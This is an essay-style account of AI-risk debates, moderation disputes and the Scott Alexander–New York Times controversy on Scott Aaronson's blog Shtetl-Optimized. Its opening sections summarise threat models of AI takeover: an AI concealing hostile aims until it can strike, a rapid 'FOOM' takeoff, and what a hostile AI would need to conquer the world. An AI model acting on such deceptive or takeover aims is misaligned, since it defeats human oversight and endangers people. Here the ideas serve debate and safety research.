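# Debates on AI risk and the rationalist community in the comments of Shtetl-Optimized

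## The blog, its readers and its comment rules

Shtetl-Optimized is the blog of Scott Aaronson, a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies the theory of quantum computing, which concerns what computers based on quantum mechanics could do that ordinary computers could not. He started the blog in October 2005. Its title combines the Yiddish word for a small Jewish town with a programming term. He has written there about mathematics, physics, politics, his own life and, increasingly since 2022, artificial intelligence. Readers respond in numbered comments, which form a thread under each post. The displayed comment count includes Aaronson's own replies and automatic notices of links from other sites. In these threads, Aaronson has argued with people who expect AI to destroy humanity and with people who think AI is overrated, and the two groups have also argued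 with each other.

Aaronson told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2023 that he had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student around 2000. He left for quantum computing because he could prove clean statements there about the questions he cared about, which he couldn't do in machine learning. In the spring of 2022, people at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, had read his blog and asked him to spend a year working on the foundations of AI safety. He wondered why they wanted a quantum theorist, but accepted. One of his projects there was watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that software can later recognize where the text came from.

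Aaronson had ties to the rationalist community long before he took the job. That movement grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky's main series of essays began around 2006 and 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and continued on the forum LessWrong. Aaronson told Filan that many of the same people read Yudkowsky, Hanson and Shtetl-Optimized, and that the bloggers read one another. From 2013 they also read Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Aaronson took Alexander's side against the New York Times in 2020, and called him "the greatest Scott A. of the Internet" in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*.

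Aaronson nonetheless declined to call himself a rationalist for nearly two decades. He listed his reasons in a June 2025 post, *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*. He had found the rationalists' preoccupation with AI inexplicable, their group houses foreign to him as a married professor with two children, and their reverence for Yudkowsky a little like a cult. His deepest reason was fear that academic colleagues and strangers online would sneer at him. He wrote that events had since removed his objection about AI and that he no longer cared about the sneers. When he asked Alexander whether there was an initiation ritual, Alexander replied that Aaronson had gone through it two decades earlier. During most of the threads, then, Aaronson sympathized with the movement but had not joined it.

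### The camps

Commenters call someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone a "doomer". An AI skeptic doubts that current methods amount to real intelligence or will lead to it. Many other commenters take the danger seriously but don't think doom is likely, and some of them work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

In his November 2022 post *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson divided people who worry about AI into two branches, with names borrowed from Judaism. The Orthodox branch included Yudkowsky and the organization most closely associated with him, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Aaronson placed himself in the Reform branch, along with what he took to be a large share of safety researchers in universities and companies.

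In his account, Orthodox worriers fear an AI that has its own aims and hides them until it can strike. It might go from seeming harmless to murderous within hours or days, a jump they call "FOOM". Reform worriers accept that this could happen but worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI. They expect a slow disaster that informed people see coming decades ahead but still can't organize to prevent. They also doubt that intelligence alone is enough to conquer the world, because a hostile AI would need electricity, a reliable way to act on physical things, and probably human allies.

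These fears lead to different programs. The Orthodox see little point in safety research on existing systems, whose dangers they consider trivial compared with the one to come, and expect little from public outreach. They discuss a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would permanently stop anyone from building a misaligned AI, such as worldwide surveillance run by an aligned one. Reform worriers fear that such an act would itself cause the catastrophe, and they consider  winning over the public almost a moral duty. They study existing systems because these are almost the only source of evidence about which safety ideas work. Aaronson explained this last point to Filan. He said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, so that something outside the researcher can show the researcher to be wrong. Alignment had lacked both for decades, but language models now supplied the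 data. He said that he and Yudkowsky had therefore traded places. Yudkowsky had spent years urging everyone into the field and now despaired of it, just as Aaronson found it getting interesting.

Daniel Kokotajlo (#9), arguing for the Orthodox side, accepted half of Aaronson's eight contrasts as roughly right, if lopsided, and called the rest mischaracterizations. He wrote that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting something like six months, and that the Orthodox also feared a pivotal act might backfire but thought that without one somebody would build a fatal AI. On human misuse, he thought there might be about a year in which people could destroy the world with AI but AI could not yet deceive and plan on its own, and he put the chance of their doing so in that year at perhaps 5 percent. He considered the risk from misaligned AI far higher. On this account, much of the disagreement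 is about the size of two risks that both sides accept. Another reader (#4) objected that the contrasts did not match the real groupings, since many people who do not expect doom are also wary of public campaigns. On LessWrong, *scott aaronson on reform ai alignment* called the labels purely harmful, good only for setting factions against each other.

Skeptics objected from the other side. Hyman Rosen (#8) liked the religious comparison because he thought both branches were wrong, just as in Judaism, since their god did not exist. He said the AI danger that people were building careers on was decades or possibly centuries away, and would look like nothing they had foreseen. Aaronson replied (#12) that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had already needed a safety team before release, to keep them from producing racist abuse, deepfakes and bad medical advice. That is a good answer to the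 charge that safety work wastes money, but it does not address Rosen's doubt about extinction.

The two branches also leave out people concerned about discrimination, surveillance or the concentration of power. Aaronson (2023) included them the following spring in *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk in Montenegro with the same title as the post. He put an "AI ethics" camp, worried about dystopia, beside an alignment camp worried about "Paperclipalypse", a joking reference to a standard thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips. His own camp advised both to start wherever progress was possible.

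### From open comments to a committee

Such arguments could run for a hundred comments or more because Aaronson let nearly everyone in and tried to answer them all. In *A Plea to End Harassment*, the reader danieltakeshi (2022) recalled often getting replies as an unknown student and marveled that a busy professor found the time. In *A low-tech solution*, Aaronson likened the old comment section to the Athenian agora, where anyone could raise anything. He thought it cowardly to ignore criticism, above all severe personal criticism. If he could not refute someone's damning view of him, he would remake his life. Over the years he made exceptions for a few groups, including antisemites and people who claimed to have settled P versus NP, the central open question of his field.

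The policy caused Aaronson serious trouble in December 2014. His account of growing up shy and isolated, posted as the 171st comment in one thread, drew wide attention and sharp criticism from feminist writers. Alexander defended him in "Untitled", an essay that compared what critics say about nerds with what people have always said about Jews: that they keep apart, dress and talk strangely, and have the nerve to succeed anyway. Aaronson was still quoting the passage in 2022 (#28 in the thread under *A low-tech solution*).

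The open comment model broke down in July 2022. An anonymous commenter filled a quantum computing thread with abuse about Aaronson's character, and Aaronson published and answered all of it. He explained why in his 12 July post, "Choosing a new comment policy" (*Archive for July, 2022*). He wanted to prove that he could now withstand bullying, and he hoped that readers would defend him. Because the commenter wrote in the language of social justice, Aaronson also wanted readers who shared that cause to either endorse the harassment or disown it. The commenter went on to abuse Aaronson's wife, who is also a computer scientist.

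By 14 July Aaronson had found that impostors had written comments under the names of four computer science professors and a graduate student. In some cases, close colleagues of the real academics had assured him that the comments were authentic. He had just begun his year at OpenAI, where his work included thinking about the misuse of language models. He wrote that the episode had left him doubting the authenticity of almost any text.

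Aaronson considered four remedies: admitting only commenters with a verifiable identity, moving to the newsletter service Substack, hiring someone to screen comments before he saw them, or leaving the threads to readers and staying out himself. A week later he decided instead to form the Shtetl-Optimized Committee of Guardians from volunteers whom he knew, personally or by reputation, or who had an honorable record on the blog. He would email them any comment that made him uneasy, and he promised to respect any clear verdict. They might tell him that the comment was fine, that he should hold it back if he could not resist answering, or that he should first confirm who had sent it. If he needed reassurance that a hostile portrait of him was false, he would ask the committee before turning to the public. He also installed software that asked commenters to confirm their email addresses (#18).

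Readers quickly found weaknesses in the plan. David Karger (#2) observed that Aaronson would still read every cruel comment first, so the trolls would still get what they wanted. He suggested that the committee read the comments before Aaronson did. Aaronson replied (#5) that he could not bear people saying horrible things about him that he was not allowed to see. He wanted people of varied politics to tell him that these things were too plainly false to need a reply. Yonah Borns-Weil (#21) thought that Aaronson's habit of answering was what attracted the trolls, and recalled that Boston had beaten graffiti by always painting over it within days. Boaz Barak (#12), a Harvard computer scientist and a friend of Aaronson's, pointed out that several of the impostors' comments had been quite reasonable, and one was even technical. Such comments would not have caused unease, so they would never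 have reached the committee.

Barak's objection proved the most important, because the system depended on Aaronson noticing something wrong in a comment when it arrived. The system also did not cover his email. In *On students as therapy*, Aaronson described trolls who pursued him by comment and email until he gave in and engaged with them, relying on the committee for moral support.

### The 2022 rules at work

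Besides the committee, the blog had a written policy that barred trolling, personal attacks, conspiracy theories, a patronizing tone and presumptuous requests, such as a demand that Aaronson respond to a long article. The March 2023 thread under his post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* shows how he applied the policy. The post explained why he doubted that a very intelligent AI would be indifferent to human good. It drew 180 comments, and three of the commenters tested his patience in different ways.

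One commenter argued that digital symbols have no inherent meaning (#100). The commenter wrote that circuit designers can choose whether a high voltage stands for one or zero, whereas matter in a living cell has a fixed meaning for the matter around it. Aaronson replied (#110) that the commenter had posted the same thing dozens of times with small changes of wording. He also asked how he could tell that the commenter was not just an array of electrical potentials in nerve cells, given meaning only by outside observers, and whether an analog computer made of wet goop would have inherent meanings. After several more rounds, he addressed the claim about cells (#132). He wrote that the genetic code is also a code, in which the same DNA base can mean different things in different places, and that another mapping could have worked as well. He warned that he would leave further comments in moderation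 unless they took the subject somewhere new. Four more still appeared by #154, all in exchanges with other readers and all restating the distinction between matter and symbol.

A second commenter raised involuntary celibacy and accused Aaronson of censoring and mocking men who suffer from it (#90). Aaronson answered that one person seemed to keep trying to turn threads on other subjects to this one, and that he had run out of patience (#91). The commenter then asked him to speak up for such men at least as often as he did for other groups, and to appear on a podcast (#104). Aaronson offered to answer if the comments stopped (#109). In a long, personal reply, he said that he did not post about the problem because he had no new ideas about it, which was also why he did not post regularly about P versus NP. The commenter praised the writing, pressed him on why he had not condemned the media's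 treatment of such men, and reserved the right to raise the matter again (#111). Aaronson did not close the subject until another reader begged him to keep his promise about moderation (#114). He then said that he would hold back further off-topic comments on it (#116).

The third complained of political bias (#135), writing that Aaronson brought Donald Trump into posts on unrelated subjects and then held back replies from Trump's supporters while letting other digressions through. The complaint had some basis, since the post had suggested that Facebook's recommendation algorithm might have won Trump the 2016 election. But Aaronson had published a different reader's calm, reasoned objection to that claim (#123). He also published the complaint and a second one (#139), and replied to neither in the twenty comments that followed. Other readers did reply; one suggested a further month's ban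 (#138), and another recited the rules and proposed a permanent ban (#143).

Aaronson did better here by staying silent than he had by arguing with the other two commenters. In both those cases he recognized the pattern and said so, but then wrote a substantial reply, which gave the commenter a reason to continue.

### Letters to the editor

By Aaronson's account, at least one troll exploited this habit. He described the method in *New comment policy*, a July 2024 post. A new commenter under a pseudonym asks a friendly, curious question about the subject of the post, and Aaronson answers. The commenter then gradually becomes more hostile and always arrives at something chosen to hurt him, such as that vaccines are poison, that his childhood bullies were right, or that he does not understand basic quantum mechanics. When Aaronson sees the pattern and starts deleting comments, the commenter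 sends emails that taunt him for running away and are full of misreadings for him to correct. The opening question passes every test of the 2022 system because it is polite and on topic, and the sender can confirm an email address. One reader (#36) noted that a language model could run the whole routine, so Aaronson might be facing a single enemy with a hundred dollars to spend on computing.

The change was prompted by a post about the attempt to assassinate Trump, the first in two decades for which Aaronson had closed comments completely. People sent him thoughtful private messages instead, which left him calmer than before. The next day he announced that he would treat every comment as a personal letter, with no expectation that he would publish it or reply. In consultation with the committee, he would publish a selection, as a newspaper does with letters to the editor, and try to answer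 those. He explained that as long as the comments were even partly open, he would feel guilty about anyone he left unanswered.

The policy was still in force in early April 2026, when its full text was posted under a February entry (Aaronson, 2026) announcing a talk in Austin by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. There is no later confirmation, but the policy probably lasted through the end of the year. Posts had also become less frequent. In the blog's twentieth year, Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing* that he could barely muster the will to post every other week.

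Most of the 60 comments under the 2024 announcement expressed relief, several of them from longtime readers who had found the abuse painful to watch. Two commenters (#21 and #28) said they mainly looked for Aaronson's own replies anyway. This near-unanimity may not represent readers' views, because the new policy already applied to that thread and Aaronson chose which comments to print. A lopsided argument in any later thread may likewise reflect his selection as much as his readership.

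Aaronson did publish comments from readers who regretted the decision. The commenter tau (#2) understood it but was sorry to lose a "particularly poignant town square", and guessed that discussion of academic subjects would survive. Michael Gogins (#33) welcomed the change but admitted having learned from the trolls and from Aaronson's answers to them. AG (#31) had valued the way Aaronson argued with civil critics of Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and asked him to do the same with civil supporters of Trump, who seemed likely to win the election. Aaronson replied (#34) that such a post was on its way.

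Seth Finkelstein (#7) wrote that nobody can engage with everyone online, because too many people argue in bad faith, and that "Internet Rationalism" has no good way of handling malicious dishonesty. Aaronson replied (#13) that Yudkowsky, Alexander and the movement's other leaders had been much better than he was at not letting such people derail them, so perhaps the failing was only his. He did not say how they managed it. His own comment in the 2022 thread (#11), two years earlier, gives Finkelstein's claim some support. Aaronson explained there that he listened carefully to all criticism because he was terrified of being wrong, and that he owed much of his scientific success to this habit. Listening to all criticism works among people who want to find the truth, but it provides no way to recognize bad faith.

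## Aaronson's defense of Scott Alexander against the New York Times, 2020–21

In June 2020 Scott Alexander took down Slate Star Codex and replaced it with a short post, whose opening Lewis-Kraus (2020) quoted in the New Yorker: "I kind of deleted the blog. Sorry." Alexander, a practicing psychiatrist, blogged under his first and middle names. Cade Metz, a technology reporter for the New York Times, was preparing an article about the blog that would include his surname. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander later gave two reasons for objecting. Psychiatrists generally hold that patients should not have too personal a relationship with their psychiatrist, and his patients would have been able to read his daily thoughts about everything. He was also afraid that someone might stalk or attack him. When the Times still planned to publish his surname, he deleted the blog, partly in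 protest and partly to keep his name out of print.

Aaronson had been helping Metz for weeks by then. He trusted him because of Metz's reporting on Google's quantum computing experiments, and had spent a couple of hours on the phone explaining the rationalists to him. When rumors of a hostile article spread, Aaronson told Alexander and others that Metz meant well and that they should talk to him. The morning he learned the blog was gone, Aaronson wrote *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, which drew 171 responses.

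### Whether to print the name

Aaronson was grateful to Alexander for "Untitled" and thought Slate Star Codex the best blog on the internet. But he was an odd advocate for pseudonymity, since he had rejected it for himself. When he started his blog, he accepted that any student, employer or date could learn his politics and insecurities from a quick search. He had long expected that fame would force Alexander to make the same choice. He even asked whether the world needed more psychiatrists whose patients knew nothing about them, since some people might seek out Alexander because of his writing. John Michael (#8) answered that Alexander already had many patients, of every political persuasion, and feared for his relationship with them. This is a good reply, because Alexander's existing patients could be surprised by what they learned about him in a way that patients of a psychiatrist who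 had always been a public figure would not.

Aaronson's argument was modest. By deleting his own blog, Alexander had shown how strongly he wanted to stay pseudonymous, whatever anyone thought of that preference. Aaronson wrote that the Times had respected other pseudonyms, including the street artist Banksy's, when publishing the real names served no public interest, so it could respect this one. Although the post's title refers to genius, an obscure blogger could make the same argument.

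Douglas Knight (#9) asked why Aaronson accepted that the Times was following a policy when his own examples contradicted it. Aaronson replied (#13) that of course the paper had a policy, and that the question was how consistently its staff applied it. Knight countered (#31) that if one reporter and one editor had made the decision, it would be plainer to write that the reporter claimed to be following orders. He later guessed (#71) that the Times wrote about someone with a professional pseudonym every day and printed the real name less than once in a thousand times, which would make Alexander an exception.

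Aaronson's Banksy example was wrong, but the error did not undermine his argument. Darij Grinberg (#19) pointed out that the Times had reported on Banksy's identity in 2016, though he allowed that the research behind the identification might be interesting enough to excuse the report. He offered better examples, including a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House and a whistleblower in the Trump administration.

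Other commenters said that Alexander had no secret to protect. Lew Quip (#21) had found the surname in under a minute, and RationalMan (#34) compared Alexander to someone who leaves the door unlocked. Aaronson agreed that the name was easy to find (#24), but Alexander still did not want it in the New York Times. Tanya (#32) pointed out that the direction of the search mattered. A reader of the blog could easily find the psychiatrist, but a patient searching for a doctor's first and last names was much less likely to find the blog. Lew Quip had claimed that such a search turned up the blog immediately, but Daniel Reeves (#26) tried it and disagreed.

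Aaronson himself used the argument from availability to defend printing Metz's name, which Alexander's farewell post had left out, as Ayberk (#10) noted. Aaronson explained (#15) that the name was already easy to find on a forum for the blog's readers. His stronger reason was that Metz published under his own name and was about to do so again.

Metz gave his side four years later in ZMD's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024). Asked what public interest the surname had served, he replied that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that a newspaper then withholds facts only for a really good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He said that he and his colleagues had discussed the matter countless times, that the ethics of psychiatry were Alexander's concern rather than his own, and that he had found the name in less than five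 minutes. This account supports Knight's suspicion that the "policy" was a judgment made by particular people. Alexander's influence is a reason to write about him, but it does not explain what his surname adds. One reader of the interview observed that a journalist can describe Charlie Sheen's effect on the film industry without giving his legal name. Another thought a newspaper would look foolish if it withheld a name that anyone could find with two searches.

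The commenter marxbro (#39) accused the rationalists of abandoning free speech as soon as a newspaper exercised it. Doug S. (#41) replied that the Times had every right to print Alexander's real name, but that they were asking it not to. Aaronson added (#46) that he had spent much of the day talking to both sides, and that Alexander had told his fans to be polite.

### Fourteen objections to the article

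The last comment in the thread (#171) reported that Slate Star Codex was back online and that Alexander was cautiously optimistic. Over the following months he left his clinic, opened his own low-cost practice and moved to Substack, where he resumed blogging in early 2021 under his real name, Scott Siskind. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February.

The same day, Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, wrote that the article could have been worse and conceded that it contained no false statements. He complained that its choice of words and omission of relevant facts constantly hinted at bad motives, and he listed 14 examples. One reader (#12) thought he had conceded too much. Metz had written that James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired over a memo, attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs there solely to biological differences, but the memo said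 that biology might explain it "in part".

The published article's omission of Covid is probably the most serious of the 14. Several rationalist writers recognized the danger early in 2020, and were then right about masks and airborne transmission while public health authorities lagged behind. Aaronson said Metz told him in June that this was part of why he wanted to write about them. Alexander remembered the same pitch, though he did not know whether it was sincere, and Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* also described the original plan as a largely positive story about Alexander's early warnings. A reader deciding whether to take the rationalists' fears about AI seriously would want to know that they had recently been right about another danger that many people dismissed.

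Both sides have a case in the dispute over Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and in the same passage described Murray's views on race. Aaronson objected that the post had nothing to do with race. Alexander had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky probably could not retrain as a programmer, and that a guaranteed basic income would help more. Aaronson called these progressive positions. The commenter marxbro (#14) disagreed, writing that the left did not regard basic income as progressive, and another reader (#58) cited an analysis that Murray's version would leave millions of poor and sick people worse off.

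The harder question was whether Metz had given a true impression with the wrong evidence. Hypnosifl (#137), a regular reader of Slate Star Codex, listed posts in which Alexander had recommended or praised bloggers who favored genetic explanations of racial gaps in test scores, and thought it reasonable to infer that Alexander found such explanations at least plausible. Ivan Zhang (#146) pointed to private emails of Alexander's that had since leaked. Aaronson referred both commenters to a book review that Alexander had published after the article (#138 and #147). In the review, a long extract of which appears in the thread (#152), Alexander wrote that he had not read *The Bell Curve*, that surveys of experts had alarmed him and he had gone back and forth on the question, and that he was far surer that all people are morally equal. Metz told ZMD that what he had written was true, that Alexander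 and his community often danced around the subject, and that he had reporting behind the passage that did not appear in the story. If so, he could have stated what he thought Alexander believed and given the evidence. Newspaper readers could not tell that the agreement Metz cited was about truck drivers.

Aaronson also complained that Metz presented rationalism only as a way into the far right, never as a way out. He argued that it can teach people who catch mainstream sources in an error to keep thinking about each question separately instead of accepting a conspiracy theory. He wrote that Alexander, through his patience with right-wing views, had persuaded some readers not to vote for Donald Trump. A commenter called atreat (#93) asked how many readers Alexander had influenced in the opposite direction. Aaronson guessed zero and said he was open to evidence (#101), but neither of them had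 any.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the rationalists, recalled in a note to the interview that she had suggested Metz check whether Slate Star Codex really was a gateway to extremism by looking at its annual reader surveys or at traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz presented this as a demand that he somehow prove statistically which side was right. He told ZMD that he had checked the passage with her before publication and that she objected only afterward. Her suggestion was still sensible, because where a blog's readers end up is a statistical question.

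The commenter atreat wrote (#117) that Aaronson's own threads were full of Trump supporters and worse, and asked what was drawing them. Aaronson answered (#124) that they came because he had attacked Trump for years. He took the question as an insinuation that he was a secret sympathizer, and banned atreat, whom he knew personally. Two weeks later, Sniffnoy (#149) suggested that Aaronson had misread an unclear comment. Aaronson, who had meanwhile exchanged emails with atreat, apologized and lifted the ban (#150).

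Aaronson's complaint about DeepMind, the AI company, is weaker. Metz wrote that its founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, like the rationalists, believed AI might turn against humanity and therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson thought this made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. He proposed instead a sentence about voices calling for safety amid Silicon Valley's mad rush to invest. But a reader (#53) who had not seen the article found Metz's sentence neutral, and Aaronson's version reads like advocacy. It is also fair for a reporter to write about people who fear a technology and conclude that they should be the ones to build it.

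### Walled gardens

Metz had also written that the rationalists' rigid and contrarian beliefs put Aaronson off. Aaronson replied that he had disagreed with some of their beliefs only because he thought them mistaken. In *Book Review*, he had quoted the journalist Tom Chivers calling him a member of the movement, but he now described a deep difference that would probably keep him from ever truly joining. The rationalists, he wrote, built "walled gardens" where they could say things that might get them fired. He thought such places no longer existed, and that he might as well tell the planet anything he told a dozen people. He preferred to look for truths that he could share openly under his own name.

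Vanessa (#36) asked which gardens Aaronson meant, since anyone could read LessWrong and many rationalists used their real names. He explained (#55) that he was thinking of in-person meetups, and that he had fallen out with a couple of people he met there because he had suggested that Metz talk to them. He later admitted (#60) that he could not remember anyone discussing a taboo subject at a meetup, which nearly removes the distinction between the meetups and the rationalists' public writing. People had talked about fluid mechanics, set theory and Covid, and played games. They feared exposure in a hostile newspaper. One commenter (#5) wrote that Aaronson had tenure and a reputation, while many of the people he had urged to talk to the press could lose their jobs over a joke taken out of context.

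### Commenters change his mind

Aaronson had ended *A grand anticlimax* by promising to keep talking to journalists, including Metz. Many commenters found this baffling, for different reasons.

Some commenters argued that Aaronson had helped an opponent. According to orthonormal (#3), no number of favorable remarks can stop a reporter from finding the five words that look bad out of context. Another reader (#69) thought Metz had misrepresented Alexander on purpose, in which case more information could not have corrected him. Aaronson answered (#67) that he had spent weeks supplying material in Alexander's favor. He later added (#99) that the article had probably started out friendly and soured as the rationalists panicked, their critics supplied material and Alexander embarrassed the paper. He thought his open approach could have worked if all the rationalists had cooperated. Tu (#85) agreed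 that the article would have been no gentler without Aaronson.

Tim McCormack (#28) argued, more simply, that further interviews would reward Metz and the Times for the piece, and that if a boss's orders excuse the writer, then nobody at the company is ever to blame. Another commenter (#29) recommended tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side stops. A third (#63) noted that reporters need sources, so losing one hurts them. Panrug (#43) asked Aaronson to imagine that the article had been about someone less talented and less lucky than Alexander, who had come through it well.

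Two days later, in *On standing up sans backbone*, Aaronson accepted the argument about rewards. He wrote that working with Metz again, even on a story about quantum computing, would reward journalism that was making the world worse. Before he reconsidered, he would want to know what part the editors had played and how Covid had disappeared from the story. He also asked about David Gerard, a longtime critic of the rationalists who boasted of having shaped the article. He would still talk to other journalists.

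Aaronson went beyond this narrow decision and criticized the Times as a whole. He recalled that it had denied Stalin's famine in Ukraine and published false justifications for the Iraq War, and said that he now looked more kindly on attempts to build an alternative to it. Ernie Davis (#28) did not see why the treatment of one blogger should shake Aaronson's faith in the paper when those failures had not. Davis did not think public debate was worse than at many other times, such as the 1930s and the McCarthy years. He also saw no substitute for the established press. The Times alone employed 1,600 journalists working in 150 countries, he said, and a handful of such papers had broken most of the important stories of recent decades. Greg Kuperberg (#58) listed Times editorials from early 2003 that urged against rushing to war with Iraq. These are good reasons not to give up on the newspaper,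 but they do not bear on the decision to refuse one reporter.

### The article's defenders

The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, a survey of the controversy, named nine critics of Metz's article, including Aaronson and Alexander, and three writers who sided with the Times. It judged Elizabeth Spiers's case the most compelling. Spiers was the founding editor of the gossip site Gawker, which she disclosed at the start of her essay. Several commenters thought her Gawker role disqualified her. Tim Converse, who had brought the essay into Aaronson's thread (#103), considered that an ad hominem argument (#116). He still thought Metz's article was terrible, but Spiers had made him doubt that the Times was pursuing a vendetta. Will Wilkinson, who had known the rationalist community since its early days, found the article neither very illuminating nor especially objectionable. Commenters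 in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (2021), a MetaFilter discussion, recommended a thread by Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book on neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement.

In Aaronson's own thread, amy (#140) had a low opinion of Metz as a reporter and an even lower one of the outrage. The commenter wrote that scientists often mistake journalists for their publicists and then call any criticism a hit piece. Nick Nolan (#17, in the thread under *On standing up sans backbone*) sympathized with the rationalists and thought they needed tougher criticism from outsiders.

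The Times's defenders are strongest when answering the charge of retaliation. Alexander believed that the paper had misrepresented him to punish him for protesting, and people he described as "in the know" had warned him that it would print something as negative as possible. But one of Metz's critics (#144) noticed that Metz could have quoted the ugliest comments from the political threads on the blog's forum and did not.

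Alexander and Aaronson both suspected that editors had forced the piece on Metz. Metz did not say this in his interview with ZMD. He said that he had tried hard to be accurate and felt that he had succeeded. He still worked at the paper and could hardly have said otherwise, but the interview is the only first-hand account of how he saw his work. It is consistent with Aaronson's original view that Metz meant well, but it also suggests that good intentions were less of a safeguard than Aaronson had assumed.

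### Aaronson joins the rationalists

Aaronson declared himself a rationalist in June 2025, just after attending LessOnline, a Berkeley conference for rationalist bloggers. In 2021 he had thought he was unlikely to take that step. The reasons he gave for hesitating so long did not include walled gardens. His opinions had not changed, and he began his time as a rationalist by arguing with Alexander and others about consciousness. Years earlier, he had suggested that consciousness might depend on the fact that nobody can copy or rewind a living brain the way they can a program.

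Aaronson wrote that five years earlier it had seemed obvious that Metz's article and the movement's other critics might destroy the whole community, but now it had a campus, more good writers than ever and a crowd of small children. The closest thing to right-wing politics he saw at the conference was a session on how moderate Democrats could defeat Trump's movement. A few days among the most committed members cannot show where a blog's many readers end up politically, and the surveys that Piper recommended would be a better guide.

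Aaronson also recalled searching for years for an explanation of the rationalists' appeal that was reasonable enough to silence the people who mocked them. His long conversations with Metz look like part of that search. He had given it up by 2025.

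## Would a smarter AI be a kinder one? The threads of 2023 and 2025

Early in 2023, rationalist friends in the San Francisco Bay Area kept asking Aaronson why he was not more frightened of AI. They thought that OpenAI, where he was spending the year, had drawn Google into a race that would use up the time left to solve alignment. They hoped he would continue his safety work there, but wondered why he didn't seem sadder. Aaronson answered that March in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* His main argument was that a very intelligent AI would probably have better goals than the doomers expect.

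Aaronson began with what he called an emotional answer. He restated the fear of AI in terms a medieval peasant could follow: an alien may soon be far cleverer than we are, its friendliness so far proves nothing, and we should destroy it unless we can shackle it. Aaronson had left high school early, partly to get away from bullies, and this argument sounded to him like the bully who stuffs clever children into lockers. At the extreme, it sounded like Pol Pot and the Nazis. He conceded that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two cases. Still, he did not yet know whose side he would take in a war with such an alien, and he wanted to hear its story first.

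The commenter dankane (#14) pointed out that being careful about which AIs to create is not like attacking a child who already exists. Aaronson accepted this (#16), but added that preventing nerds from existing also seemed bad, since the Nazis would still have been evil if they had only sterilized Jews. In reply, dankane (#18) said that sterilization is wrong because it takes away people's freedom to have children, and that the right comparison is a couple who decide not to have any. Aaronson did not answer, but later, in a half-joking exchange about abortion (#53), he endorsed the right of every person and company to refrain from creating a superintelligence. This greatly weakens the analogy, at least as a reply to people who want nobody to build one.

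### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

Yudkowsky's case for doom relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's could devote itself to making paperclips. The name comes from geometry, where a step along one of two perpendicular directions makes no progress along the other. Aaronson instead proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that a mind that grows more intelligent also moves at least a little toward better goals. He wrote that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could exist, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. But in his view, it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that degree.

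His evidence came from human history. Education has helped people get what they want, but it has also led them to care about more people, and he gave it some of the credit for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He argued that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis cannot expect education to improve people morally, because it would only make students better at pursuing the goals they already had. He also found it strange that the paperclip AI in the doomers' story would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a later essay against the thesis, opens with his line about education.

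Joshua Zelinsky (#13) suggested that education may improve people because human brains happen to respond to it that way, so we can't infer anything from it about minds in general. Aaronson did not reply to him, but his post had already allowed one exception among humans. He wrote that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan get the bomb, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons.

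Aaronson also called the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the thesis. He thought the Allies had won partly because the more moral side attracted the better scientists, and he dismissed most of the professors who became Nazis as resentful mediocrities. This is the weakest evidence in the post. Noah (#19) pointed out that the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, for a government that purged its own intellectuals. TGGP (#95) thought the losing side had lost because it was smaller, as usually happens. Tom Bouely (#11) named brilliant people who did great harm, such as Fritz Haber, who developed chemical weapons for Germany in the First World War. gmoo (#170) recalled that John von Neumann, one of the Allied scientists on Aaronson's list, had advocated a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union.

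Of these four, Aaronson answered only Bouely (#15). He said that the good side had better scientists, who built better weapons, and then drew a distinction that the post had lacked. In his experience, kindliness is unrelated to intelligence or education, but the ability to make justified moral decisions in unfamiliar situations is related to them. This is less reassuring about AI than he seems to have intended, because an AI might be excellent at working out what is right and still lack the kindliness that would make it care.

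### Two figures of 2 percent

Aaronson used the figure of 2 percent for two different things. In his previous post he had introduced a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the danger was so small.

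Aaronson then gave a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity. The 2 percent figure is low largely because of how he worded the forecast. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or anything else, far above 2 percent. He expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, because it would be involved in everything, but survivors could still disagree about how much it had mattered.

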